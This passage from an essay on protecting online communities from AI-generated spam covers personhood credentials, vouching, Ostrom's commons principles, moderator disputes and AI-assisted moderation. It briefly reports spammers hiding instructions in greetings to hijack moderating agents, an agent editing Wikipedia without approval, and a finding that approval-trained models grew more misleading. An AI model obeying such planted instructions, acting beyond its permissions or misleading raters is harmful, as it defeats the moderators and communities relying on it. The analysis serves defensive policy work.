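Limits on each person work only if a person can't open many accounts. Wiz estimated that Moltbook had 88 agents per person, so a limit of one post a day per account would have allowed the average owner 88 posts a day. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and brought in outside security companies, but still couldn't protect its votes.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to limit accounts without collecting names. An issuer, such as a government, checks that somebody is a real person and gives them at most one credential. The person can use cryptography to prove to a website that they hold a credential without revealing which one. The site can tell when the same credential is used again, but it can't identify the person or link them to accounts on other sites.

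This would make it harder to run thousands of accounts, but it wouldn't prove that a person wrote a post. The holder can give the credential to an agent or rent it to a spammer. A person could also get credentials from several issuers. It would do little to stop the slop pull requests, because most of the accounts sent only one and could easily have belonged to different people.

People lose privacy mostly when the issuer checks that they are real and haven't enrolled before. This usually requires official documents or a biometric measurement, such as the iris scans the company World uses. People without documents may be unable to take part. Those who write under a false name for fear of their government may not trust an issuer's promises, because a mistake in the cryptography or a later change in the rules could expose them. In 2025, after University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted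 AI-written comments in a Reddit debating community, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site would use outside services to check that users were human while keeping them anonymous.

Existing members can also vouch for newcomers. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author before their first submission. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. Vouching needs no biometric data, but it favours people who already know someone in the field.

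Trusted accounts can do harm too. Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, notes that in two major incidents, attackers published malicious software from developer accounts that projects already trusted. These were the xz backdoor, hidden code in a widely used compression tool, and the Shai-Hulud worm, which spread through software packages. GitHub plans to let people bypass its limits automatically if they have an older account or a previously merged pull request. An agent's operator can get an old account just by waiting, so account age is weak evidence that an account can be trusted. A merged pull request is better evidence if someone reviewed it.

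One weakness of registering agents is that the most careful operators are the most likely to comply. Wikipedia's bot approval works for people who want their programs to be accepted, but the agent TomWikiAssist edited without approval. Registration would be more attractive if it brought benefits such as higher limits or a separate review queue. GitHub counts an agent's requests towards its user's limit, which avoids the need for a separate register when the agent uses that person's account.

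### Moderators and Ostrom's principles

The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed forests, pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations, and described what the successful ones had in common in *Governing the Commons* (1990). These communities had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions, and the people affected could help change those rules. Members watched for violations, first offences brought mild penalties, and disputes were easy to settle. Outside authorities let the community govern itself, and larger systems had several levels of organisation.

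English Wikipedia meets many of these conditions. Its editors wrote and enforce the AI rules, and anyone can question a deletion. Noroozian and colleagues use Ostrom's work to argue for clear limits on how AI companies use shared data, with penalties for breaking them.

Stack Overflow's owners and moderators disagreed about how to enforce its ban on AI answers. The site banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release, because many looked good but were wrong. In May 2023 the company told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts and suspending users on suspicion of AI use, arguing that they were wrongly punishing many honest people. Moderators replied that they didn't rely on detectors alone, and in June hundreds of moderators and other volunteers went on strike. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on what evidence would justify removing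 a post.

The company was right to worry about false accusations, because they can easily outnumber correct ones. But moderators had to live with the answers and had little say in the decision, which Ostrom's principles are meant to prevent. The final agreement gave the site a rule that the moderators, its "monitors" in Ostrom's terms, had helped to write.

Mild first penalties are harder to apply to agents. They work in a village because the offender depends on the pasture and will be back next year. An account that sends one pull request and disappears never reaches the second penalty, and neither did the typical DSEWiki account, which was active for two hours. Members of the communities Ostrom studied also knew one another. Her principles are therefore a better guide to governing a site's regular members than to handling a crowd of strangers, unless penalties follow an agent's operator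 from one account to the next.

AskHistorians moderators remove jokes, short replies and any answer that isn't detailed and comprehensive, whoever wrote it, because Reddit's voting favours whatever appears early. This policy existed before ChatGPT and doesn't depend on recognising AI, but somebody qualified has to read the answers. The moderators also judge whether people have used AI, and Gilbert admits that they have banned real people by mistake. The community has an appeals system, but some of those accused left anyway.

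Gilbert credits volunteer moderators for much of the difference between Reddit and Wikipedia, where about 5% of content is AI-generated, and LinkedIn, where the estimate is as high as 40%. Moderation probably helps, but people also post on LinkedIn to promote themselves and their employers, which gives them more reason to use AI. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to each cause.

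Other communities have chosen rules that are easier to enforce. Reddit's largest open-source community began cracking down on AI-generated projects in October 2026. Smith (2026) objects in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* that the crackdown could exclude legitimate developers. The Linux kernel project instead accepts AI-assisted code but makes a human contributor responsible for it. This gives maintainers somebody to question, although they still have to review the code.

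Volunteers can also lose their motivation. *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026), from the Godot Foundation, the organisation behind a free game engine, explains that reviewing code is tedious but rewarding when it teaches a newcomer who may later become a reviewer. If the feedback goes to a machine instead, reviewers lose that reward and the project may lose a future maintainer. A better filter could reduce the number of code submissions without solving this problem, if most of the remaining ones still come from agents.

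### Can agents help with moderation?

Wikipedia has used automated moderation for nearly twenty years. ClueBot NG, a bot that learned to recognise vandalism from examples, has reverted bad edits since 2010. Its developers chose a setting at which it would wrongly revert about one good edit in a thousand, and at that setting it caught about 40% of vandalism. With the same rates, a bot on the forum with 1,000 posts would remove 40 spam posts and about one honest post, leaving people to deal with the other 60 spam posts.

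ClueBot NG broke down four times in early 2011, which allowed Geiger and Halfaker to measure its effect in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). Without it, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long. People and other tools eventually reverted them, so the bot's main contribution was speed. This is unusually good evidence that automated moderation helps a real site, though vandals in 2011 were probably less adaptable than today's agents.

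Agents built on language models could do more than remove posts. One could have noticed that the thirty-nine Transformers requests made the same change and shown them to a maintainer as a group. It wouldn't have needed to know who or what wrote them, and rewording the descriptions wouldn't have hidden the similarity in the code. But an agent that reads posts can be attacked through them. Spammers on Moltbook hid instructions in friendly greetings, and a moderating agent that obeyed such instructions could approve the posts it was meant to stop.

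In Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), users propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Since July 2025, X has also let outside developers' AI systems propose notes, but people still do the rating.

De, Bakker and colleagues tested a related idea in *Supernotes* (2024). On 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note won enough support to be shown. They used a language model to combine the existing notes on a post into many new versions, and a second model to predict which version would appeal to people with different views. In an experiment with 100 posts, participants preferred the new note to the best existing one 75.2% of the time.

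*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested AI-written notes on X over three months. Users with different political views rated them more favourably than human-written notes on the same posts. This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment because the raters were ordinary users of the system. But the ratings measure whether people find a note helpful, and people can find a well-written note helpful even when it is wrong.

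That risk grows if developers train their systems on the ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, models trained on an audience's approval usually became slightly more misleading. Community Notes may be safer because a note has to satisfy people on opposing sides, who are likely to notice different errors. They could still share a mistake, especially about a technical subject that few of them understand.

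AI systems can also propose notes much faster than people can assess them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), co-written by members of the Community Notes team, identifies this risk. X requires AI systems to earn permission to propose notes, then expands or reduces that permission according to how people with different views rate their work. This limits volume without requiring anyone to detect AI text, and systems gain more access by writing notes that people find useful.
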